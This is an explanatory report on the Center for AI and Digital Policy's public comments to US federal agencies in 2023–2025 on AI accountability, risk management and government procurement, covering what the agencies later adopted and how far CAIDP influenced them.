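# Christabel Randolph and CAIDP's comments to US agencies on AI policy

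## Who filed the comments and what a public comment can do

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is an independent non-profit organization in Washington, DC, that works on artificial intelligence law and policy. It trains advocates and researchers, publishes a country-by-country assessment of national AI policies called the *AI and Democratic Values Index*, and writes to governments about how to regulate AI, often through public comments. When a US federal agency asks for views in a public notice, anyone may respond in writing, and the agency usually posts the responses online.

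From 2023 to 2025, CAIDP sent its comments mainly to four bodies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical standards and guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that direct how federal agencies use and buy AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gathered comments for the 2025 AI Action Plan. Christabel Randolph, CAIDP's Associate Director, coordinates its statements to federal agencies, though there is little public evidence that she wrote any particular one.

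### CAIDP and Randolph

In a March 2023 letter to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President, CAIDP (2023) reported working with policy experts in over 60 countries and advising the European Union, the Council of Europe and UNESCO, among others. Marc Rotenberg, CAIDP's founder, signed the letter as president, and Merve Hickok signed as research director. CAIDP's team page, *Spring 2026 Research Group*, now lists Rotenberg as executive director and Hickok as president and policy director. Rotenberg (2022) had told the advisory committee that promoting public participation in AI policy was one of CAIDP's core goals.

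CAIDP says on its statements page that it writes both in response to requests for comment and unprompted, when it considers an issue important enough. For some consultations it also sets up a web page with the agency's notice, a short list of its own recommendations and practical advice for others who want to comment. The filings overlap a good deal because their recommendations come from a fairly stable set of texts: the Universal Guidelines for AI, a human rights framework that Rotenberg helped draft; the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics; and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

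Randolph coordinates the Legal Group, the part of CAIDP's research staff that covers US law. In summer 2026, most of its members were undergraduates or students of law and public policy. Randolph qualified as a lawyer in Bangladesh, is a member of the New York bar and holds a master's degree in technology law from Georgetown. Before joining CAIDP, she held leadership positions in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East.

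Three outside biographies, all titled *Christabel Randolph*, describe her role at CAIDP. MIT Technology Review introduced her to an event audience as a CAIDP Law Fellow who ran its US AI Law and Policy Group. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, calls her Associate Director and says she manages the same group. Tech Policy Press, an online publication that lists her as a contributor, credits her with coordinating CAIDP's statements to congressional committees and federal agencies and with leading its work with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. None gives the date of her promotion, but CAIDP was calling her Associate Director by spring 2025. The biographies describe her job and give no basis for inferring her own views on AI accountability.

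### The submissions and who signed them

The signatures matter because someone can coordinate a statement without writing it. The table combines CAIDP's own list with the register of comments that NIST published in 2024 and CAIDP's page *Federal Election Commission*, which covers a 2023 consultation about AI in campaign advertising. "Unconfirmed" means that the public listing or summary names CAIDP as the filer but doesn't name an individual.

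| Date | Agency | Subject | People named as authors or signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2023 | National AI Advisory Committee, through NIST | The committee's report to the President | Rotenberg, Hickok and board member Wonki Min; not Randolph |
| April 24, 2023 | OMB | Renewed call for a rulemaking on AI | Unconfirmed; Randolph not named in the listing |
| June 12, 2023 | NTIA | AI accountability | Unconfirmed; Randolph not named in the listing or summary |
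| October 13, 2023 | Federal Election Commission | AI in campaign advertising | Unconfirmed |
| February 2, 2024 | NIST | NIST's tasks under the 2023 executive order on AI | Unconfirmed; NIST's register names only CAIDP |
| April 29, 2024 | OMB | Responsible procurement of AI | Unconfirmed; Randolph not named in the listing |
| March 7, 2025 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Identity theft and coerced debt | Unconfirmed; Randolph not named in the listing |
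| March 15, 2025 | OSTP | Recommendations for the AI Action Plan | Unconfirmed; Randolph not named in the listing or summary |

Given her job, Randolph may well have signed some of the later comments. Unless a comment's signature block names her, its positions can be attributed only to CAIDP, and even a signature would not show who drafted which passage. CAIDP's letters to Congress are separate from these comments. Randolph signed one dated May 20, 2025, along with Rotenberg, Hickok and two research assistants. It is printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025).

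CAIDP's list omits its NIST and Federal Election Commission filings, so the lack of a listed comment on NTIA's 2024 review of open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) does not prove that CAIDP never filed one. A consultation page alone does not prove that CAIDP filed a comment either. In *Copyright Office*, a page from 2023, CAIDP announced only that it intended to comment on a study of AI and copyright. CAIDP's 2023 complaint to the FTC about OpenAI differs from a public comment because it asked an enforcement agency to act against one company.

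### The executive order behind the 2024 consultations

Three of the 2024 consultations resulted from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave agencies many tasks on AI safety, civil rights and government use, and several agencies asked the public for help. NIST (2023) published its request that December, with comments due on February 2, 2024. The order also told NTIA to review the risks and benefits of open-weight models, and NTIA (2024) counted more than 300 comments in that consultation. Richard Revesz (2024), then head of OMB's regulatory review office, listed OMB's work under the order, which included a memorandum on how agencies use AI, another on how they buy it, and a request for information on privacy impact assessments. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which called for an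 AI Action Plan and told OMB to revise its two memoranda. The revocation removed the instruction behind the agencies' work but did not by itself cancel everything they had written under it. NTIA's accountability inquiry was not part of this sequence, because it opened in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order.

### When an agency has to answer

A comment has the most legal force when an agency proposes a binding rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, the agency usually publishes a notice describing the proposed rule, takes written comments, considers them, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act requires only that this statement be "concise" and "general", but courts have added a duty to reply to significant comments, meaning roughly those that would call for a change in the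 rule if they were right. If the agency ignores such a comment, a judge may find the rule arbitrary and set it aside.

The Supreme Court restated this duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) and applied it in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). In the second case, commenters had asked whether a federal air-pollution plan would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out. The Court put the plan on hold during the litigation because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer that objection adequately. The agency was free to disagree with the commenters, but it had to address their point.

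Requests for information carry no such duty. The agency has proposed no rule for a court to strike down. The agencies were open about this in the notices that CAIDP answered. NTIA (2023) promised to rely on the comments, along with other public engagement, in drafting a report. OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) on procurement stated only that comments "may be used" to inform decisions. OSTP promised in 2025 to take comments into consideration. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research center at Utah State University that also took part in the accountability inquiry, reminded NTIA that it "cannot impose binding rules."

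On its page for the accountability inquiry, *NTIA Request for Comment*, CAIDP tells would-be commenters that the agency may disagree but that "you are entitled to a 'reasoned response' to your recommendations." CAIDP repeats this advice on its Copyright Office page and, two years later, in *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The advice is legally wrong for all three consultations, because it describes the standard for rulemaking and none of them proposed a rule.

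The advice is easier to defend as a view of how agencies ought to behave. People who spend weeks answering an agency's questions can fairly expect to learn what became of their answers, and an agency that explains its choices is easier to hold to account. CAIDP made a related point in its March 2023 letter, which urged the advisory committee to publish draft recommendations for comment. The letter cited as a model a federal task force on AI research that had published an interim report, invited responses, received 24 of them and held a public listening session. But a commenter who responds to a request for information has no grounds to sue if the agency doesn't reply.

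Two of the consultations CAIDP followed fall between a proposed rule and an open request. In November 2023, OMB (2023) published the full draft of its memorandum on agencies' use of AI, with comments due by December 5. A draft gives commenters specific wording to support or oppose, and outsiders can later see what changed. But the document was a memorandum to agencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters of agency management and contracts from its notice-and-comment requirements.

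That exemption is relevant to one of CAIDP's oldest demands. In the March 2023 letter, CAIDP called for a "very delayed rulemaking" by OMB on agencies' use of AI, which it said the AI in Government Act of 2020 and an executive order from the same year required. The Act in fact directs OMB to issue a memorandum and to publish a draft for comment. The November 2023 draft therefore did much of what Congress had ordered, but it created neither the regulation nor the court-enforced duty to answer comments that the word "rulemaking" suggests.

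The campaign advertising case is the other hybrid. In *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), the Federal Election Commission asked for comments on a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen to amend an existing regulation to cover deliberately deceptive AI advertisements. CAIDP supported the petition. The commission received more than 2,000 comments, according to Commissioner Sean Cooksey. An agency that denies such a petition must briefly state its grounds to the petitioner, but it does not have to reply point by point to everyone who wrote in support.

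### How to tell whether a comment had influence

Agencies did not have to explain what they did with CAIDP's comments, so any claim of influence rests on comparing what the agency had published before, what CAIDP asked for, and what the agency issued afterwards. The relevant evidence includes whether the agency cited the comment, whether its final text matches the request, and whether the agency or other commenters had already proposed the same thing.

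A citation is the most direct evidence of a comment's influence, since it shows that someone on the agency's staff read the comment and used it. The use may be slight, as agencies also cite comments for background, in a list of organizations that share a view, or to disagree. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, because NIST's register for the 2024 request has roughly 240 entries, from Google and OpenAI to private individuals, and no agency discusses each of that many submissions in a final document.

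Comparing a comment with an agency's text requires checking who has to act, whether the text requires or only encourages the action, and what happens if they don't act. CAIDP asked NTIA for *mandatory* impact assessments, which are documented studies of the harm an AI system may do, along with audits and certifications. An agency report that praised impact assessments but left them voluntary would address CAIDP's subject while rejecting its main point. Much of the dispute over AI accountability in these years was about whether such measures should be mandatory, so counting shared topics would make almost every commenter look successful.

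Claims that a comment influenced policy most often fail because the agency had already proposed the idea. NTIA said in its April 2023 announcement that it wanted to hear about audits, assessments and certifications, so a later NTIA endorsement of audits is weak evidence of CAIDP's influence. A move from voluntary to mandatory audits would be stronger evidence. Similarly, OMB's November 2023 draft already contained minimum risk management practices for AI uses that affect people's rights and safety, five months before CAIDP commented on procurement.

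CAIDP's approach makes it harder to tell whether its comments influenced policy. In four of the five main recommendations in its March 2023 letter, CAIDP asked officials to carry out something the government had already endorsed or, on CAIDP's reading, was already obliged to do: the President's call for AI legislation, OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the OECD principles and the OMB rulemaking. This is sensible advocacy, because officials find it easier to act on an existing commitment than to adopt a new one, but it means that when the government does act, CAIDP's letter is only one of several possible causes. Other advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, answered the same NIST request. Since CAIDP openly asks other commenters to support its recommendations, similar wording across a docket could reflect its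 organizing as easily as a common source.

The strongest evidence that CAIDP influenced an agency would be a specific demand that CAIDP and few others made, that was missing from the agency's notice or draft, and that the final text adopted with a citation to CAIDP. Without a citation, CAIDP may still have had influence, but a match alone cannot prove it, particularly where dozens of groups wanted the same thing.

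## NTIA: AI accountability in 2023 and open-weight models in 2024

On April 13, 2023, NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, with 34 questions about how to hold companies to account for the AI systems they build and use. The request covered voluntary and regulatory measures that give outsiders reliable evidence that a system is legal, effective and safe. NTIA called providing this evidence "assurance" and compared it to financial auditing, which helps investors trust a company's accounts.

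In its notice, NTIA tied accountability to responsibility for decisions and to "adequate internal or external enforcement." It listed laws that required audits, such as New York City's rule on bias audits of automated hiring tools, and bills in Congress that would require more. It also asked how supposed accountability measures might mask risks, which became a central issue in CAIDP's reply.

NTIA (2023) received roughly 1,447 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals, nearly half of whom objected to AI companies training their models on copyrighted work without consent. About 175 came from organizations, of which about 48% were from industry, 37% were advocacy non-profits and 15% were academic and research bodies. CAIDP's comment was therefore one of about 65 from advocacy groups. NTIA published its own conclusions in March 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*,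 written mainly by Ellen Goodman (2024). According to the report, an NTIA employee read every comment.

### CAIDP's six recommendations

CAIDP filed its comment on June 12, the last day of the consultation, and CAIDP summarizes it in six points.

CAIDP began with the principle that companies should not release unsafe AI products. It noted that President Biden had said at least twice that companies must make sure their products are safe before making them public. NTIA had said much the same when it announced the inquiry, but CAIDP and NTIA still had to settle who would check a product's safety and what would happen if the product failed.

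CAIDP also wanted accountability practices to protect fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Auditors would then examine more than whether a product works as advertised, since a facial recognition system could accurately identify people at a protest and still threaten their rights.

CAIDP referred to its usual texts for the content of these practices. Under the Universal Guidelines for AI, an institution should deploy a system only after adequately evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks, and must take responsibility for the system's decisions. The OECD's looser accountability principle makes organizations answerable for the proper functioning of their AI systems according to their role, the context and the state of the art.

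CAIDP's most concrete request was for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life. An audit is an examination of the system or the company's controls against set criteria, and a certification is an independent body's statement that the system has met such criteria. CAIDP wanted these measures to make systems transparent and auditable, and to let people contest decisions and trace how they were made. A single check before launch would not be enough, because developers update their systems and customers put them to new uses.

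CAIDP's fifth point was that accountability needs clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. CAIDP ended by asking the United States to support a comprehensive international AI treaty covering both government and business. In its advice to other commenters, it named the Council of Europe's treaty.

### The dispute over legal standards

CAIDP argued that accountability practices "will have no meaningful impact" without legal standards and remedies. If an auditor finds that a hiring tool scores applicants from one racial group lower, the auditor needs a rule about how large a difference is acceptable before calling this a failure. The Center for Democracy & Technology, another commenter, pointed out that a technical standard for bias audits would have to set that limit, which is a policy choice. Even if the audit finds a clear failure, the employer may keep using the tool unless someone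 can force it to stop, and the rejected applicants may get no remedy.

CAIDP applied this reasoning to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations on identifying and managing AI risks. In a passage that Goodman quotes, CAIDP objected that a voluntary framework "does not set adequate and appropriate incentives for accountability." It suggested certification programs under a federal AI law instead. Other commenters had similar worries. The Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law warned that audits and certifications would not create accountability without strong, enforceable consumer and civil rights protections. Mozilla was concerned about "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its system look trustworthy.

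The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with more than 450 member companies, filed a very different comment the same day. SIIA (2023) argued that self-assessments and more transparency would provide enough accountability for most AI systems. It opposed uniform mandates, including external audits and government approval before sale, because they would slow useful innovation and burden smaller companies. In its view, a system that seriously threatens someone's legal rights or public safety needs stronger checks than a spam filter.

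SIIA was open to some regulation. For high-risk systems, it wanted the agencies that already oversee each sector to choose the right mix of measures, and it cited the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices as perhaps the most robust existing model. It also saw possible value in a federal law that would define high-risk systems and direct agencies to write requirements for them. That law would override state AI accountability laws, which SIIA feared would become a costly patchwork.

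CAIDP and SIIA disagreed most sharply about what "accountability" means. CAIDP considered remedies essential to it. SIIA wanted NTIA to treat liability and redress as separate subjects, and recommended a definition that the United States and the European Union had agreed on in May 2023. Both organizations cited the OECD's accountability principle, but SIIA relied on OECD guidance that distinguishes accountability from liability. Under the definition SIIA recommended, a company could be accountable for a harmful system by documenting it and disclosing the results, and other policy would determine whether the company owed the victims anything.

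SIIA's best reply to CAIDP was that much of the necessary law already exists. Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, applies whether a person or a program screens the applicants. CAIDP's claim of "no meaningful impact" is therefore too broad, because where the law already forbids a harm, even a voluntary audit can produce evidence for a regulator or a court. Regulators can also use consumer protection law against false claims about a product, as the Federal Trade Commission did against sellers of apps that supposedly detected melanoma from phone pictures.

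CAIDP's argument is stronger where no law defines what level of harm is unacceptable, or where nobody outside the company sees the assessment. SIIA expected companies to act responsibly partly because accurate, less biased systems are more useful to customers. That incentive is weaker when a system's mistakes harm someone other than the customer, such as a rejected job applicant who did not choose the software and may not know that the employer used it.

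### What NTIA recommended in March 2024

NTIA took a broader view of accountability than SIIA had wanted. Goodman describes a chain that starts with information about a system, continues with an evaluation of it, and ends with consequences through regulation, legal liability or the market. On this account, disclosure alone does not make a company accountable. NTIA grouped its eight recommendations into guidance, support and regulatory requirements. The table compares CAIDP's requests with NTIA's position before and after the consultation.

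| CAIDP's request | NTIA in April 2023 | NTIA in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No release of unsafe products | Companies should ensure safety before release | Companies should prove their claims; some systems need evaluation before release |
| Protection of rights and democratic values | Inquiry covers systems that affect people's rights | "High risk" includes risks to rights as well as safety |
| Use of the Universal Guidelines, OECD and UNESCO texts | Cites the OECD principles among others | Cites the OECD principles; builds some recommendations on NIST's work |
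| Mandatory assessments, audits and certifications | Asks about voluntary and mandatory measures | Mandatory independent evaluation for some high-risk systems |
| Legal standards and enforceable remedies | Links accountability to enforcement | Treats consequences as essential; asks agencies to work on liability rules |
| Support for an international treaty | Asks about consistency across countries | Supports international standards work; recommends no treaty |

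NTIA accepted much of CAIDP's reasoning on remedies but postponed a decision. It advised agencies to work with interested parties on recommendations about how existing liability rules apply to AI and whether they need additions. This work would help settle who is responsible when a system causes harm, but NTIA's advice gave injured people no new right to sue. Although NTIA recognized that some agencies might need new powers, its eight recommendations did not include a comprehensive AI law of the kind CAIDP wanted.

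### Mandatory assessment: the request and the result

Of CAIDP's requests, NTIA came closest to adopting the one for mandatory assessment. CAIDP wrote that accountability "should be based on mandatory impact assessments, audits, and certifications throughout the AI lifecycle." NTIA's sixth recommendation was for federal agencies to use existing or new powers to "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" of high-risk AI models and systems. NTIA explained that such systems "should in some circumstances be subject to mandatory independent evaluation and/or certification."

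Both texts use the word "mandatory", but NTIA's recommendation covers far fewer systems. CAIDP's summary makes no exception for low-risk AI, while NTIA limited its recommendation to systems with a high risk of harming rights or safety, and even then only in "some circumstances." Under CAIDP's proposal as summarized, a spam filter and a program that helps a hospital decide whom to treat would both need assessment, audit and certification. NTIA's recommendation would almost certainly not cover the spam filter. The hospital program would need an independent evaluation only if an agency judged it to be high-risk, had the power to require an evaluation and chose to do so.

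NTIA came closer to CAIDP on timing. It wanted some systems evaluated before release and throughout their use. It did not extend this to every system, because AI was likely to become part of so many products that universal certification before release would be impractical.

The two also differed on who would do the assessing. Goodman classes impact assessments as self-assessments, which a company can carry out itself, as distinct from independent evaluations such as audits. NTIA thought self-assessments were valuable but unlikely to be enough, since companies may judge themselves too kindly and often keep the results private. Its recommendation therefore focused on independent evaluation and did not specifically require the impact assessments that CAIDP had listed first. Some industry groups preferred self-assessment. Like CAIDP, BSA, another software trade association, supported mandatory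 impact assessments, but NTIA cited it for the suggestion that government require these for high-risk systems instead of independent audits.

NTIA was cautious for practical reasons. Commenters told it that AI audits had no agreed standards yet and too few qualified auditors. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and other commenters feared that compulsory licensing would protect large companies from new competitors. NTIA thought government could keep the costs of mandatory audits manageable, for example by having auditors build on companies' internal assessments. It also recommended more federal support for standards, test data and auditor training.

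Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, argued for mandatory audits more directly when he presented the report. He told reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", such as those that directly affect physical safety or health, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). NTIA could not impose such audits itself, so the recommendation depended on other agencies and, where they lacked the power, on Congress.

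### NTIA's citation of CAIDP

NTIA used CAIDP's comment in the part of its report on technical standards. Goodman explains there that a voluntary standard may cover how a company should measure a risk but not how much risk is too much. Separate legal or regulatory requirements must therefore "set norms and compel adherence." The footnote to that sentence cites NIST's framework and CAIDP's comment, including CAIDP's proposal for certification under federal law and its criticism that the framework is voluntary.

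The citation is weak evidence that CAIDP changed anyone's mind at NTIA. NIST had already recognized in its framework that companies might need guidance on acceptable risk from laws or regulations, which is why NTIA cited the framework first. Goodman had also criticized weak audits before the report came out, and the term "audit-washing" comes from a 2023 law review article she wrote with Julia Trehu.

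Many other commenters also shared CAIDP's support for mandatory measures. In its footnote on that dispute, NTIA names the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, the research institute Data & Society and the AI developer Anthropic among the supporters of various mandatory measures, but does not name CAIDP. The supporters of voluntary commitments included OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce. Between April 2023 and March 2024, NTIA moved from asking about mandatory evaluation to recommending it for some high-risk systems. CAIDP may have contributed to that change, but NTIA received similar advice from many others, and the European Union was close to adopting its own requirements for high-risk AI.

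### Open-weight models

NTIA left open-weight models largely out of the accountability report because they were the subject of its separate review under Executive Order 14110. These models are difficult to audit in the way CAIDP and NTIA had in mind. An evaluator can test a model before release, but anyone who downloads it can train it further. Goodman notes that such changes can make a model safer or more dangerous, so the original evaluation may not hold for the versions people use. Watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in AI-generated content to identify its source, has a related problem. Some methods depend on keeping details of the watermark secret, which may be impossible when the software is open.

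NTIA published its request on February 26, 2024, and received 332 comments. CAIDP lists no comment of its own in this consultation.

In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the available evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and be ready to act if they grew. A study of the consultation later found that NTIA had not responded to the comments it received, though the law did not require it to.

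Federal policy has since become more favorable to open weights. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went beyond NTIA's advice to monitor these models and said the government should encourage their development and use.

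## NIST and OMB: risk management and government purchasing of AI in 2024

In 2024, CAIDP responded to two requests that grew out of Executive Order 14110. On February 2 it commented on NIST's AI risk guidance, which is voluntary for companies. Its April 29 comment was about government purchasing of AI, on which OMB can issue binding instructions to federal agencies. NIST's register and CAIDP's own list record the filings but not their contents, so what CAIDP specifically asked for and who signed the comments are unconfirmed. CAIDP's March 2023 letter and its comment to NTIA state its general positions, which can serve as a baseline for judging what NIST and OMB later published.

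### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organization that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to predict which patients will get worse could use these functions.

The hospital governs the software by deciding who is responsible for it, what rules apply to it and who may switch it off. It maps the risks by working out what the software is for, where staff will use it and whom a mistake could hurt. It measures the risks by testing the software, for instance by checking whether it misses more sick patients in one ethnic group than in another. It manages them by deciding which to deal with first and whether to fix the software, limit its use or abandon it. Governing continues throughout, and the hospital repeats the other steps as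 the software or the patients change.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, made this harder. The hospital knows what its prediction software is for, but the developer of a chatbot can't foresee everything millions of users will ask of it. The executive order therefore required NIST to supplement the framework with a companion document on generative AI.

### What NIST asked in December 2023

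NIST (2023) asked which risks the companion should cover and how organizations could manage them. Its list of possible topics included human rights impact assessments, the documents that best help people contest a decision, ways to trace and disclose incidents, and checks before an application reaches the public. NIST also asked how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the organization that deploys it and the end user.

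The request covered four other tasks. The first was guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm. NIST asked, for example, how to measure whether a system adds to the risk of chemical or biological weapons or helps attackers break into computers, and whether test methods hold up over time and across sectors. The second was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or behave dangerously. NIST asked who should be on a red team, what such tests miss, whether small companies could afford them, and whether to test the model alone or the whole product built on it. The third was synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. NIST asked about labeling and detection, how easily someone could defeat them, and how to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images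 of real people. Finally, NIST asked for ideas for a plan to promote AI standards internationally.

NIST limited responses to 25 pages and preferred specific, actionable information to general statements about challenges. It handled its work on the minimum safeguards for federal agencies, which OMB was then drafting, separately.

### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024, NIST published the companion, the Generative AI Profile. The profile describes 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, help with making weapons, harmful bias and leaks of personal data. It suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks, arranged under the framework's four functions. NIST emphasized governance, testing before release, tracking where content comes from and disclosing incidents.

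The profile is more detailed than the framework but is also voluntary, so companies face no penalty from NIST for skipping its suggested actions. The profile therefore did not resolve CAIDP's 2023 objection to NTIA that a voluntary framework gives companies too little incentive to be accountable. NIST could not have resolved it alone, because the order directed NIST to write guidelines, and CAIDP's remedy was certification under a federal AI law, which Congress would have to pass.

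The profile's contents are also poor evidence that CAIDP influenced it. NIST had already raised testing, documentation and incident disclosure in its request, so these topics could have appeared in the final text without CAIDP's comments.

NIST released a draft of the profile on April 29, 2024, along with drafts on secure software development, synthetic content and global standards. It accepted comments until June 2. CAIDP lists no response to any of the drafts, but its list is incomplete.

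It is also unclear whether CAIDP responded to NIST's next large consultation on AI risk. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked how to secure AI agents, which are systems that can take actions on a user's behalf. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments and links to most of them. CAIDP's name does not appear, but the paper covers only a selection from a much larger docket. NIST's own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting to them.

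Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that trade associations again wanted voluntary guidance. They doubt that the label "voluntary" means much, because "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect." A court may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care in a negligence suit. Insurers may require it, as may the government when it buys software.

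If they are right, CAIDP underestimated what voluntary guidance can do. But each of these routes depends on someone outside NIST choosing to adopt the standard, and a company that doesn't sell to the government, buy the relevant insurance or expect a lawsuit can still ignore it. Federal purchasing is the most direct of the three, because OMB can tell every agency what to demand from vendors.

### CAIDP's calls for OMB rules

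CAIDP had been pressing OMB since October 2021, when it sent the office a statement on the need to regulate federal agencies' use of AI. A 2020 executive order had required OMB to post a roadmap for its policy guidance by June 2021, and the AI in Government Act, passed in December 2020, gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum to agencies. In its March 2023 letter, CAIDP (2023) said it had warned that OMB's delay put fundamental rights and public safety at risk. CAIDP repeated its call on April 24, 2023.

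CAIDP was right that OMB was late. OMB published a draft in November 2023 and issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, about two and a half years after the statutory deadline. CAIDP lists no comment on the draft, and it submitted its procurement comment a month after the final version.

### M-24-10: conditions on agencies' use of AI

M-24-10 applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a public benefit or that control equipment in a dam. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to put minimum practices in place, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI*. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

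Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have it evaluated by someone who had not helped develop it. Afterwards, the agency had to monitor the system, train the staff who used it, and make sure people could intervene. When the AI affected people's rights, the agency also had to look for and reduce discrimination, consult affected communities, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review. Where practicable, people could opt out and deal with a person instead.

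M-24-10 came much closer than the NIST profile to the mandatory assessment CAIDP had asked NTIA for, because an agency needed permission to skip a required practice. But it bound only agencies, so a company selling the same program to a private employer had no duties under it. It also gave no new right to sue to people whom an agency had wrongly refused a benefit.

### The procurement consultation

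Federal agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so they often can't carry out these practices without a vendor's help. An agency can't check a benefits program for bias if the vendor refuses to provide the necessary data or access. OMB opened its consultation on procurement the day after issuing M-24-10. It asked what access to documentation, data, code and models vendors should provide, and which tests vendors should run instead of agencies. It also asked how purchasing could reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content and protect civil rights, according to JD Supra's *A Call for Public Input on AI Procurement*. OMB asked for responses of no more than eight pages.

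CAIDP's list of statements gives only the title and date of its answer. Six other groups, led by EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice, jointly filed *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024) the same day without CAIDP, so their requests don't indicate what CAIDP asked for. CAIDP's March 2023 letter contains only a broad recommendation that governments commit to fairness, accountability and transparency when they develop, buy and use AI for public services.

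In *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology policy think tank ITIF, urged OMB to support voluntary standard terms for AI contracts, which would align purchases with M-24-10. It argued that such terms would make buying more efficient and open federal contracts to a larger and more diverse group of vendors.

That is plausible, especially for small companies that can't afford to negotiate different wording with every agency. Voluntary terms also would not weaken M-24-10 itself, since agencies had to meet its minimum practices regardless of their contracts. But an agency that leaves out a right to test the system may discover after paying for it that it can't complete the required assessment. It must then abandon the purchase, seek a waiver or pay the vendor again for access. A mandatory term would prevent this, but it would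 reduce flexibility and might deter some bidders.

OMB's purchasing memorandum of September 2024, M-24-18, required agencies to obtain from vendors the information needed to follow M-24-10, but it did not impose a single contract clause on all agencies. According to AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*, M-24-18 also directed agencies to promote competition among AI vendors and to work together on purchasing. It did not apply to new solicitations until late March 2025, by which time President Trump had ordered OMB to revise both memoranda.

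### What OMB kept and dropped in 2025

More than a dozen civil society groups wrote to OMB in March 2025 to defend the safeguards. According to EPIC (2025), they singled out M-24-10's minimum practices and its public inventories, in which agencies list their uses of AI. CAIDP separately asked OSTP that month to carry the purchasing memorandum forward.

On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22. It kept the inventories and most of the minimum practices, merged the two categories of risky AI into one called "high-impact" and gave agencies another year to comply. Congress had required the inventories in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which the ACLU (2025) cited in the coalition's letter.

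In its March 2023 letter, CAIDP asked for legislation to implement the five principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document. The two memoranda on use can be compared with that request.

| Principle CAIDP supported | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation, monitoring | Kept, with independent review as part of the impact assessment |
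| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Agencies must look for discrimination and reduce it | Separate duty dropped; impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Data privacy | No separate minimum practice | No separate minimum practice; impact assessment covers privacy |
| Notice and explanation | Public notice, and notice to people whom a decision harms | Both dropped from the minimum practices; inventories kept |
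| Human alternatives | Human review, and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal kept; opt-out dropped |

The loss of individual notice weakens the right of appeal that OMB kept. Someone who doesn't know that a program helped reject their application has little reason to appeal. CAIDP's letter had asked governments to halt the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. Neither memorandum did so, though both presumed that some kinds of biometric identification needed the minimum practices.

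In M-25-22, OMB still required contracts for high-impact AI to let agencies monitor the system and follow the minimum practices. It also told agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to favor American AI. OMB therefore kept the core of the purchasing policy that CAIDP wanted to preserve, but narrowed the safeguards CAIDP supported.

OMB replaced M-24-10 after only a year, which supports CAIDP's longstanding preference for regulations. Repealing a regulation normally requires another round of notice and comment, and opponents can challenge the repeal in court. OMB could replace its memoranda without facing either. The inventories, which are required by statute, survived the change, which suggests that a statutory duty is even more secure than one set by regulation.

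### Later changes to AI contracts

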